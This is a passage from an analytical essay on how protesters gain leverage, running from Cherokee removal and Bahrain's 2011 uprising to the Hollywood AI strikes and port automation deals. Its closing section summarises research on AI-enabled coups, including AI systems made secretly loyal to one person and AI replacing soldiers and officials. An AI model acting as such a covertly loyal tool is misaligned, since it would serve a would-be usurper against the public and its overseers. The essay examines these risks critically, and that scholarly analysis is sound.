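The Cherokee then went to the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court declined to hear their suit, ruling that they were not a foreign nation. Two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, brought the next case. Georgia had ordered white men living among the Cherokee to swear loyalty to the state, and it sentenced the two men and nine others to four years of hard labour for refusing. Worcester and Butler turned down pardons so that they could appeal. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the Cherokee were a distinct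 community in whose territory Georgia's laws "can have no force".

This was as complete a victory as the one the Montgomery plaintiffs won in 1956, but it changed almost nothing. Georgia, which had not sent a lawyer to the hearing, kept the missionaries in prison. Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". He did enforce federal law when he cared about it, and within a year he was threatening to send troops to South Carolina, which had refused to let officials collect the federal tariff. Worcester and Butler gave up their case, and the governor released them in January 1833.

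Georgia had already begun to give away Cherokee farms and goldfields by lottery. The federal government still wanted a treaty, and got one in December 1835 at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. About twenty men, including Boudinot and Ridge's father, signed it. They had come to think removal was inevitable. The elected government rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it with no votes to spare. In 1838 Cherokee delegates brought Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, nearly the whole nation.

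By the deadline that May, only about 2,000 Cherokees had left. General Winfield Scott and about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen forced the rest from their houses into stockades, and most travelled west that autumn and winter. Butler, who went with them, thought that about 4,000 people had died in the camps and on the road, but nobody knows the true number.

### Land without labour

The Cherokee refused to cooperate with removal for ten years. They would not sell their land or sign up for the journey, and most would not leave until soldiers came. When Jamaican apprentices or Montgomery's bus passengers refused to cooperate, businesses suffered. Georgia did not depend on anything the Cherokee did from day to day and wanted them gone, so a strike would not have put pressure on it. The historian Patrick Wolfe drew this distinction in a 2006 article on settler colonialism, in which newcomers want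 a territory for themselves and have little use for the people already living there.

White Americans had once needed the Cherokee. In the eighteenth century traders bought their deerskins, and Britain, France and later the United States competed for alliances with them. In 1814 several hundred Cherokee fought under Jackson at Horseshoe Bend against a hostile faction of Creeks. After 1815 no European power threatened the region, and the deerskin trade had collapsed. Although the Cherokee of 1830 were better organised and better known than their grandparents, they had less leverage.

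The Cherokee did have one source of leverage, because American officials preferred to take Indian land by treaty. For several years the elected Cherokee leaders could delay removal by refusing to sign one. But the signatures didn't have to come from those leaders, and once officials found twenty other men willing to sign, the refusal of nearly everybody else had no practical effect.

Another possible explanation for removal is that there were too few Cherokee to matter. White Georgians outnumbered those in the state by more than thirty to one, which certainly made removal easier. But the Seminoles in Florida, who numbered only about 5,000, fought removal for seven years. The war killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million, although Congress had set aside only $500,000 to move all the tribes. The government gave up and left a few hundred Seminoles where they were. A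 small group that supplied no labour could therefore impose a heavy burden, but the Seminoles did so by war, and most of them still lost their homes.

Racial ideology is another possible explanation. Many supporters of removal thought that Indians could never live as equals among white people, and without that belief they might have offered the Cherokee citizenship. But white Georgians thought no better of Black people, and they held more than 200,000 of them as slaves and had no wish to send them away. Contempt for both groups helps to explain why Georgians felt free to mistreat them, but whether they expelled a group or kept it depended on what they wanted from it. Georgians wanted labour from Black people, so slaves could do damage by leaving, as they later did to the Confederacy.

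### Bahrain's uprising

In 2011, Bahrain's government could manage without many of the country's citizens, though nobody in it wanted to expel them. Bahrain is a small island monarchy in the Persian Gulf. The ruling Al Khalifa family are Sunni Muslims, but most citizens are Shia, and many of them say the state discriminates against them in jobs and housing.

The fullest account of the uprising is the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011). The king appointed the commission of foreign jurists that wrote it, so its criticisms of the government, including its evidence of torture by his police, are especially credible. The report is less reliable where the commission had to depend on what officials told it.

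Protests began on 14 February, three days after the fall of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt. Protesters first asked for an elected government, fairer access to jobs and housing, and action against corruption. Police killed one man on the first day and another the next. On 17 February they cleared the protesters' camp at a roundabout in Manama, the capital, and killed four more people. The crowds grew, and by many accounts more than 100,000 people marched on 22 February, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. Such estimates are rough, and those for a pro-government rally the day before ranged from under 120,000 to 400,000.

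In response to disruption on this scale, the crown prince withdrew the army, let the protesters return to the roundabout and offered talks. The king pardoned 308 prisoners and replaced four unpopular ministers. For almost a month the police mostly left demonstrators alone, and nobody died. Anderson could fairly cite those weeks as an example of rulers who listened because they could not carry on as usual.

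The talks failed in March. By then many protesters wanted the whole regime gone, fights had broken out between Shia and Sunni, and some groups had attacked South Asian workers. On 13 March demonstrators blocked the main road through Manama's financial district. Troops from neighbouring Gulf states began to arrive the next day. The king declared a state of emergency on the 15th, and security forces cleared the roundabout for good on the 16th.

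### Two general strikes and the dismissals

Trade unions called two general strikes. They called off the first, planned for 20 February, when the army left the streets, but a great many people stayed off work anyway. Bassiouni and colleagues repeat an estimate that 80 to 85 per cent of employees took part, but warn that accurate statistics do not exist. The estimate is hard to believe for the whole workforce, which was 83 per cent foreign (about 375,000 foreigners and fewer than 78,000 Bahrainis), so it may describe Bahrainis alone. The second strike lasted from 14 to 22 March, and by its end the army had checkpoints across the capital.

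The unions ended the second strike. They said senior officials had promised that nobody would suffer for joining it. The dismissals began that same month. The Ministry of Labour later counted 2,464 dismissals in private companies, including the national aluminium smelter, the oil company and the airline. The unions reported that 57 of their 216 leaders had lost their jobs. In April the head of the civil service announced that government agencies had dismissed nobody for disciplinary reasons. By November his office had confirmed 180 dismissals and, after consulting prosecutors, overturned another 1,639 that ministries had requested.

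An employer with money can replace strikers quickly, as the teachers found. Their union boasted that its first strike had "paralysed" the Ministry of Education, but within days the ministry had hired temporary replacements. Although the union said these replacements were unqualified, the ministry planned to give some of them permanent contracts.

The strikers were not completely dispensable. In a survey by the chamber of commerce, 97 per cent of businesses said the events had hurt them, and 22 per cent said losing employees had stopped their work completely. But these losses fell much more on shopkeepers and builders than on the state. Bahrain had no income tax, and oil made up about 79 per cent of its exports. During the protests, its richer neighbours promised it $10 billion in aid over ten years.

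Most of the dismissed workers eventually got their jobs back. Outside pressure helped considerably, because the government needed its trading partners' goodwill more than it needed any particular teacher or smelter worker. Bahrain's trade agreement with the United States included promises about labour rights. American unions complained that employers had punished people for striking, and the US Labor Department's Office of Trade and Labor Affairs (OTLA) investigated. The International Labour Organization also took up the matter.

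### Foreign police and neighbouring troops

A few policemen joined the protests in uniform on 22 February, and the Interior Ministry later arrested 110 of its staff for staying away from work or disobeying. The army and the rest of the police followed orders.

Many members of Bahrain's security forces were not Bahraini. The army had about 12,000 employees, and Bassiouni and colleagues report that a large number came from Iraq, Jordan, Syria, Pakistan and Yemen. Barany (2020), in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, explains that the Gulf monarchies hire foreign soldiers because they have few citizens and plenty of money. The blog post *A Look at Contract Foreign Soldiers Among Gulf States* quotes his figure that 64 per cent of staff at Bahrain's National Security Agency in 2009 were foreigners. It also quotes an exiled sociologist who says that almost the entire rank and file is foreign,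 but he gives no source, and the claim is probably exaggerated.

The government recruited more security personnel during the crackdown. Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown* (2011) reported that recruits from Pakistan had enlarged the national guard and riot police by as much as half. Nabeel Rajab, a Bahraini human rights campaigner, told the channel that Shia citizens could not join these forces. *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain’s Regime Stability*, published by the Middle East Institute in Singapore, describes how the rulers turned to Pakistan's Baloch minority because they could find few willing recruits at home whom they trusted.

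About 5,000 troops came from neighbouring countries, mostly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but they did less than many people believe. According to the government, they guarded important sites and never confronted demonstrators, and the commission found no evidence that they had abused anyone. They did, however, move into bases that Bahraini units had left to deploy on the streets, and their presence showed both sides that the king would not run out of soldiers.

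Religion might explain these events better than citizenship does. Most Bahrainis in the security forces were Sunni, and many Sunni citizens saw the uprising as a Shia bid for power. The government encouraged that view by blaming Iran, although the commission found that the government's evidence did not establish a link between Iran and particular events. An army of Sunni citizens might well have stayed loyal too. The two explanations are hard to separate because the rulers recruited foreigners, most of them Sunni, partly to avoid relying on Shia.

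In November 2011 the king publicly accepted the commission's report, which detailed over 500 pages what his police had done. Global Issues' *Bahrainis Demand More Than Cosmetic Reforms* (2012) reported that a local rights group counted 31 more civilian deaths in the next four months, and that some 100,000 people marched again in March. The protesters got neither an elected government nor a new constitution. A court dissolved the main opposition party in 2016. In April 2024 the king pardoned more than 1,500 prisoners, many of them held because of the unrest, but several leaders of the uprising stayed in prison.

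### How often civil resistance works

Two failures prove little, because anyone could choose two successes instead. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to count every campaign between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. They collected 323, according to *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Epicenter's interview with Chenoweth. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) reported that about 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

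They attribute the difference mainly to the number of people who take part. More people are able and willing to join a march or a strike than a guerrilla band, and a bigger crowd contains more people whom soldiers and officials know. Some of those soldiers and officials then stop obeying orders. In Belgrade in October 2000, for example, police let a crowd take the parliament building from President Slobodan Milošević's government, and some officers later said they had feared their own children were in the crowd.

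People may choose nonviolent methods where the government is already weak, which would make those methods look more effective in the figures than they are. Small campaigns that failed early may be missing from the records. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley have shown that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots and stone-throwing. The data set still supports the modest claim that unarmed people have often defeated armed governments.

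By Chenoweth's count, about 70 per cent of nonviolent movements that demanded systemic change succeeded around 2000, but only about 30 per cent did by the late 2010s. One of Chenoweth's explanations, summarised in Waging Nonviolence (2017), is that governments have learned how to respond. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth also blamed the movements, because the average campaign drew a smaller share of the population than in the 1990s and organisers relied too much on street demonstrations and neglected strikes. A crowd that social media brought together in a week may look as large as one that unions took years to build, but it can withdraw less of the cooperation a government depends on.

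Chenoweth is also known for a rule of thumb that no government had survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. In a 2020 update, Chenoweth named two exceptions, Bahrain's uprising and a 1962 revolt in Brunei. Both were small oil monarchies whose rulers got help from foreign troops, who in Brunei were British. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they are the exceptions one would expect if crowds win by making soldiers and officials change sides.

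The sociologist Sharon Nepstad tested that idea by comparing uprisings. In *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) she compared three that succeeded with three that failed, and the clearest difference was how the armed forces behaved. In 2013 she compared three countries from the Arab Spring. Egypt's army abandoned Mubarak, Syria's army split, and Bahrain's stayed united. She attributed the Bahraini army's unity to what its soldiers gained from the regime and to their religion and foreign origins. Two more recent uprisings fit her account. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army refused to keep shooting at protesters, and the prime minister fled. In October 2025 an elite unit in Madagascar joined the crowds, and the president left the country within days.

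Soldiers may refuse to fire because they think the order is wrong, because the government has stopped paying them, or because they expect the other side to win. So a defection isn't always a change of conscience, and in Madagascar the officers took power themselves.

### Industrial workers

If leverage matters, who is protesting should matter too. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups had dominated opposition movements around the world since 1900, then looked at how each country's level of democracy changed. Democracy levels rose more after movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes than after others, such as peasant movements. The result was most robust for industrial workers.

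Their explanation is that industrial workers usually want democracy and are able to fight for it. Workers in mines, factories and ports meet every day, often have unions, and can stop production that a government depends on. The study cannot separate the effect of stopping production from the effect of being organised, and countries with many factories differ from farming countries in ways that statistical controls cannot fully capture. Still, the finding is what Piven's account of interdependent power predicts.

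Working in industry does not guarantee protesters leverage. Bahrain's smelter and refinery workers had unions and went on strike, in keeping with the theory, but Gulf employers had recruited abroad for decades and could find other workers more easily than most. Bahrainis complained that foreigners accepted lower pay and worse conditions. This competition reduced Bahrainis' political power as well as their income.

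### Living on oil

The theory of the rentier state is an attempt to explain why governments like Bahrain's can resist demands for democracy. A rentier state depends on income from a resource, usually oil, and has little need to tax its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 to describe Iran. Rulers who need taxes have to bargain with taxpayers, and in parts of Europe that bargaining helped to create parliaments. Oil income allows rulers to avoid such bargaining and hand out money instead.

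The political scientist Michael Ross gave the theory its best-known test in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, he found that the more a country relied on exporting oil, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for its income, its religion and whether it was in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations:

- oil lets governments tax lightly and spend generously, so people ask less of them;
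- it pays for larger police forces and armies;
- it can make a country rich without moving people into the industrial and service jobs in which they learn to organise.

The second and third bear directly on leverage, because they concern who can enforce the rulers' wishes and who can stop work.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that Ross had mostly compared countries with one another. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, and the Gulf states had ruling families before anybody drilled there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. Generally the countries did not, and in some of the tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

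This is a strong objection to the simple version of the theory. But for much of the period Haber and Menaldo studied, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that rulers only began to rely on that profit after they nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that from about 1980 oil did seem to hold democracy back. Anar Ahmadov's review of 29 studies, published the same year, also found a negative link between oil and democracy on average, though it varied a good deal between regions. The most reasonable conclusion is that oil helps existing autocrats to survive. There is little sign that it destroys democracies, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

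Bahrain has since become a small test of the claim about taxes. Its oil is running down, and it introduced a value-added tax of 5 per cent in 2019 and doubled the rate in 2022, but Bahrainis have gained no more say in choosing their government. A few years in one country cannot refute the theory, but rulers who come to depend on taxes may still be able to govern without people's consent if they can rely on their police.

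A government that depends on oil revenue still needs workers to produce the oil. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and by the end of December output had fallen from nearly six million barrels a day to less than the country used. The Shah left Iran in January. Bahrain's strikers could not cut off oil production in the same way, because more than four-fifths of the country's crude came from an offshore field shared with Saudi Arabia and run by the Saudi state oil company.

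## Bargaining over AI while people's work and consent are still needed

Hollywood's screenwriters were harder to replace than Bahrain's teachers. On 2 May 2023, about 11,500 screenwriters stopped work in a dispute over pay, staffing and AI. Late-night talk shows went off the air at once, according to Screen Daily (2023), and studios halted productions whose scripts were unfinished. ChatGPT was five months old and no studio could rely on it to write a series, so the writers were bargaining over their possible replacement while the studios still needed them.

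### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union, wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts and to keep its members' scripts out of AI training. It also wanted to stop studios from treating AI output as source material, because writers usually earn less for adapting or rewriting material than for writing original scripts. In a summary dated the day before the strike, WGA (2023) reported that the studios had rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

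After 113 days of the writers' strike, the studios improved their offer, promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script (ABC News, *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios*, 2023). The union rejected the offer and stayed on strike for 148 days in total, or 102 working days by the Pew Research Center's count (2024).

The contract that ended the strike still allowed studios to use AI, but made it less useful for cutting writers' pay. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a company can't hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite, because the contract treats the writer as the first author. Companies also can't require anyone to use AI, and they must tell writers when material comes from it.

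The union did not get the ban it sought on using scripts to train AI. It only reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already forbids this. A likely reason is that a strike could deny the studios new scripts but not the old ones, which they already owned.

The strike by the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, covered some 160,000 performers and lasted 118 days, from July to November. Members feared that studios would scan their faces and voices and then use the copies without them. The union won the first rules requiring consent and payment for such copies, which the industry calls digital replicas. Its president, Fran Drescher, and chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told members that their solidarity had given the union "the necessary leverage".

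They were probably right, since the studios' offers to the writers improved as the stoppage went on. But AI was one issue among many. The WGA estimated that its proposals were worth $343 million a year more to writers than the studios' offer, so nobody can say how much of the strike was needed to win the AI rules. People outside the dispute also lost money. The Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated that the two strikes cost California's economy about $5 billion, including losses in catering and hospitality.

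### The contracts of 2026

Neither union struck when these contracts ran out in 2026. The writers reached a four-year agreement after about three weeks of talks (Fortune, *Screenwriters union and Hollywood studios reach a surprise deal*, 2026). They seem to have had less leverage than before. *WGA members easily ratify new contract to end 148-day strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) described their worry that jobs would be scarcer after the strike. When members ratified the new deal, the guild's president spoke of "industry contraction" (WGA, 2026). Streaming companies had cut back on new series, which has little to do with AI but makes any one writer easier to do without.

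The guild's main aim this time was to rescue its health fund. In 2023 the writers had asked for a ban on using scripts to train AI. The new contract keeps the AI rules agreed that year and, according to the WGA summary, adds that a company licensing scripts to train a commercial AI system must tell the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers.

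The actors got more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists about a dozen changes on AI. Producers could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking, but they will need consent for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. Another clause protects strikes, since a studio might otherwise one day keep filming with replicas of the striking actors. During a strike, producers may not use an actor's replica for work that needs consent and that the actor could have refused.

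That clause covers replicas of real people. The contract deals separately with "synthetics", AI-generated characters who look human but aren't recognisable as any particular person. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, whose appearance in 2025 alarmed many actors. People in the industry expected the union to demand that producers pay what an actor would have earned into a fund whenever they used a synthetic. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studio sources said this "Tilly tax" was out of the question because studios were not yet using synthetics.

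Instead, producers stated that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. Producers must notify the union and bargain first, and if they break these commitments, the union can seek damages larger than an actor's pay. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so arbitrators will have to. Crabtree-Ireland expects this uncertainty, and a process that takes about a month for each case, to deter producers. That may work while synthetics are a novelty, but if synthetics come to save millions on every film, producers will have good reason to go to arbitration. More than 91 per cent of the actors who voted approved the deal, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

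### Automation at the ports

Dockworkers can do damage faster than writers can, because a ship that nobody unloads starts losing money the same day. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States. President Biden could have gone to court to suspend the strike but refused, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The strike lasted three days. Fortune (2025) reported that the dockworkers went back after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years, on condition that the two sides also reach a deal on automation by 15 January.

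Talks then broke down over semi-automated equipment. The ILA told its members that it welcomed new technology only when "a human being remains at the helm", and claimed that no machine could outperform skilled workers. If that were true, employers would gain less by automating, though they might still prefer slower machines because machines don't go on strike.

The union and employers reached a deal a week before the deadline. According to Supply Chain Dive (2025), it bans fully automated terminals and equipment (those "devoid of human interaction") until the contract ends in September 2030. Employers must also consult the union much earlier when they plan to buy new technology. But the old contract already barred full automation, according to Labor Notes. An unnamed source told Fortune that ports would have more freedom to modernise, provided they hired new workers as they did so. The union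 therefore kept a protection it already had, and accepted some of the machines it had opposed in return for guaranteed jobs. Nearly 99 per cent of its voting members approved the deal.

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belong to a different union and work under nearly the opposite rule. The employers' association there, PMA, quotes a contract that forbids the union to interfere with "labor-saving devices" and recognises that robotic terminals displace workers. That union first accepted mechanisation in 1960, in exchange for job guarantees and better pensions. Neither union's bargain requires employers to believe that replacing a crane driver with a machine is wrong.

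### Protest inside AI companies

For several years the engineers who build AI were very hard to replace, and some of them used this to put pressure on their employers. In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

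The Defense Department carried on with other contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. By then its employees had less leverage. The company had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about fifty people over sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The ordinary job market seems to have weakened these engineers' bargaining position before AI could do much of their work.

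OpenAI's staff had far more success with a threat to leave. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

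The threat worked because OpenAI was worth little without these employees and they had somewhere else to work. They also had money at stake, since the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. They used their leverage against a non-profit board whose job was to hold the company to its public mission. The speed of their victory is not evidence of whether they or the board had the better case.

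In July 2026, staff of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", about the speed at which the industry develops its most capable systems. Such a letter can attract attention and show that people who know the technology are worried. But it does not withdraw labour, and people who sign it and keep working are still building the systems that worry them. By contrast, OpenAI's directors had to respond to a staff letter in 2023 because the signatories might not come to work the following week.

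### How much of the work AI now does

It is hard to judge how long AI companies will depend on their staff, partly because the best-known figures come from the companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its AI system, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged using its own models to rate the work.

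OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours.

Both companies sell AI and have an interest in making it look capable. There is less evidence from outside the companies, and it is less favorable. In a July 2026 study of two unpublished research questions, Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents could do all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

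Even accurate figures would not directly measure workers' leverage. If Claude writes four-fifths of the code, Anthropic can't necessarily do without four-fifths of its engineers, because somebody has to decide what to build and check that it works. The few people who do this could become harder to replace while their colleagues become easier to replace. In a few years, a walkout by a few dozen senior researchers might still stop a project, but a petition from thousands of programmers would not.

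### Residents and data centres

AI companies also need land, electricity and planning permission. Residents near a proposed data centre usually supply no labour to it, but their elected councils can often refuse to rezone a site or to connect it to city water. In February 2026, for example, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, removed a data centre from a redevelopment plan after residents crowded a meeting to object.

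This leverage is local, and companies can look for another site. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, which would have used city water. The developer changed the cooling system to use much less water and continued the project outside the city limits. American officials similarly got round the Cherokee leaders' refusal to sign a treaty. Refusal works better when nobody else can give permission. If enough towns refuse, or if companies need a power supply that few places have, residents can at least make building slower and more expensive.

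Most objections from people who live near data centres concern water, noise and electricity bills, and many people would object to a cement works for the same reasons. A blocked data centre is therefore weak evidence that its neighbours oppose AI.

### Why people who are threatened later may not help

Writers, dockworkers and engineers would have more leverage if they acted together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, argue that automation makes this difficult because it reaches different people at different times. The people whose work AI can already do protest alone, while those it will affect later wait because they think the danger is distant or exaggerated.

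Park and Tegmark illustrate this with digital artists. In 2022, AI-generated pictures were promising but flawed, and some artists wanted to fight at once while others thought the threat was hype. Within a year the pictures were much better and, according to Park and Tegmark, many artists had lost income. Their evidence for the artists' hesitation is a handful of social media posts, which illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how common the hesitation was.

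Their model treats the conflict as a series of battles. A movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people is split into m parts, and its opponents, who are s times as strong in total, are split into n parts. Each battle pits one part against another, and the movement wins it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + sm/n).

Each win moves the fight into the opponents' territory and each loss moves it into the movement's, until one side has no territory left. Suppose the opponents are twice as strong in total but split into ten parts. Under the formulas, a fully united movement has about an 80 per cent chance of winning overall. A movement split into five parts has a one in three chance, and one split into ten has about a one in a thousand chance.

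Uniting has a price, which each member pays in advance, for instance by striking over somebody else's job. Park and Tegmark write c for this price, b for what a member would gain in each later period if the movement won, and r for how steeply the member discounts the future. If uniting would raise the chance of winning from q₀ to q₁, a self-interested member joins only when

(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c.

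In this model, people may stay out for several reasons. Short-sighted people have a high discount rate r, so later gains count for little. Defeatists think q₁ is hardly better than q₀. Others underestimate the strength of the opposing side and think their help isn't needed. Park and Tegmark add that AI executives encourage such beliefs when they play down future dangers or call the technology inevitable.

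The model partly assumes its conclusion, because it assumes that a united movement brings its full strength to every battle. Real coalitions quarrel, and a strike by film writers does not stop container ships. The model also treats people as purely self-interested, which would make it hard to explain why British households gave up sugar for the sake of strangers. Hollywood also showed more solidarity than the theory might predict. Writers and actors were on strike together for over two months, and famous actors with little to fear from replicas stopped work alongside actors with a lot to fear. The artists' lack of a union that could call a strike may explain their weakness better than their failure to see the danger.

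The dock contract fits the argument about timing better. In their joint statement, *Tentative Agreement Reached on New Master Contract* (2025), the ILA and USMX promised to protect "current ILA jobs". A union answers to its current members, and someone who might have become a docker in 2035 has no vote on the contract. Park and Tegmark fear that people who lose their economic usefulness one group at a time would eventually lose their political bargaining power too. None of these disputes can test a claim that large.

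### A moral norm or the terms of a contract

These protesters mostly won concessions. The studios conceded to end the strikes, the port employers to secure six years of labor peace, and OpenAI's board to save the company. Google's pledge on weapons looked more like a moral commitment because it applied to all the company's future work, but Google abandoned it within seven years.

Some writers did make a moral claim. One told LAist that "AI generated work is not creative work" and so cannot stand on its own as a book can when someone adapts it. The contract treats AI work this way for pay and credit. But the clause binds only the companies that signed it, and it doesn't restrict what audiences watch.

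The best candidate for a changed norm is the rule that nobody may copy a performer's face or voice without permission. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would become a model for other industries, but the actors' rule on consent has spread further. Video-game performers struck for almost eleven months in 2024–25 and won similar protection. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 against imitating a person's voice without permission, and California made some vague contracts for digital replicas unenforceable, including for performers without a union.

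This norm predates the strikes. New York has required consent for the use of a person's picture in advertising since 1903, and fake pornography and imitations of singers had also alarmed legislators. The actors took a rule that most people already accepted and extended it to a new technology. That was easier than persuading people that it is wrong to replace an actor with a synthetic character that copies nobody.

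The writers' contract expires in May 2030, the actors' in June and the dockworkers' in September. If AI can do much more of their work by then, employers will have less reason to renew the clauses that protect jobs. The practice of asking for consent before using someone's face will probably last if it has become a moral norm, because people would then expect studios to ask even if they no longer needed actors.

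## What happens to protest if AI can replace workers, officials and soldiers

Hollywood's actors could bargain over digital replicas in 2023 because studios still needed living people in front of the camera. Several writers on AI have asked what would happen if companies and governments needed hardly anyone. Combined with Anderson's account of moral bias, their work leads to an argument that goes roughly like this:

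1. People who can enforce their wishes without answering to anyone seldom heed claims from those below them.
2. What most often limits them is that they depend on other people for work, taxes, purchases and obedience.
3. AI could take over so much of this that the dependence would mostly end.
4. People on whom nobody depends cannot easily stop the powerful from carrying on as usual.
5. So a society with such AI would lose much of one source of moral correction.

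Anderson makes the claim about unaccountable power, and Sharp and Piven developed the claim about dependence long before anyone applied it to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predict that AI could end this dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the case about soldiers and officials.

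The conclusion about moral correction goes beyond all of these sources. Anderson does not seem to have extended her argument to AI. Kulveit and colleagues, who do not cite her, ask whether institutions will keep giving people what they want, and say they are not judging whether those institutions are just. The conclusion depends only on the weak reading of Anderson, because it is that correction would become rarer, not that it would stop.

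### How people could become dispensable

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without people, which keeps them serving human needs even when nobody is steering. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived without it. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues also follow Charles Tilly in arguing that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers.

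AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to a rival whose AI decides faster, and a government may fear that its army would lose to a rival's for the same reason. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to acquire, so people could become less capable before AI can fully replace them.

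Drago and Laine name their "intelligence curse" after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. They expect employers of office workers to stop hiring juniors first, and then to dismiss increasingly senior staff. This order matters for protest because people who were never hired cannot go on strike.

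They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate other governments' budgets in the same way, they would have less reason to care whether their citizens could earn a living.

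Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that anyone who wants to seize a state today needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. They describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to himself before the government adopts them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them an enormous advantage in strategy and hacking.

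*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It predicts that as such abilities spread, much smaller groups will be able to attack important digital systems at a politically useful moment. That seems plausible, but shutting down a power grid for a day is far easier than governing a country afterwards. Wide access would also help dissidents and rival officials, not only people planning a coup.

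### Information without protest

Rulers learn from protest about grievances that frightened people would otherwise hide. A government with enough AI might think it no longer needed protest for this, because it could read everybody's messages and learn what they resent. China's censors already do something similar. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could delete them. The censors left a good deal of harsh criticism alone but deleted posts that might bring people into the streets, whether or not those posts criticised the government. Officials could therefore read complaints without having to face protests.

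On Anderson's view, this kind of listening may pick up a grievance described in a private message, but it misses that somebody who makes a demand in person also claims the right to an answer. People also change what they write when they know they are being watched, just as slaves on Douglass's plantation learned to tell strangers that they were content. An AI system that studied their messages might wrongly report that they had no grievances.

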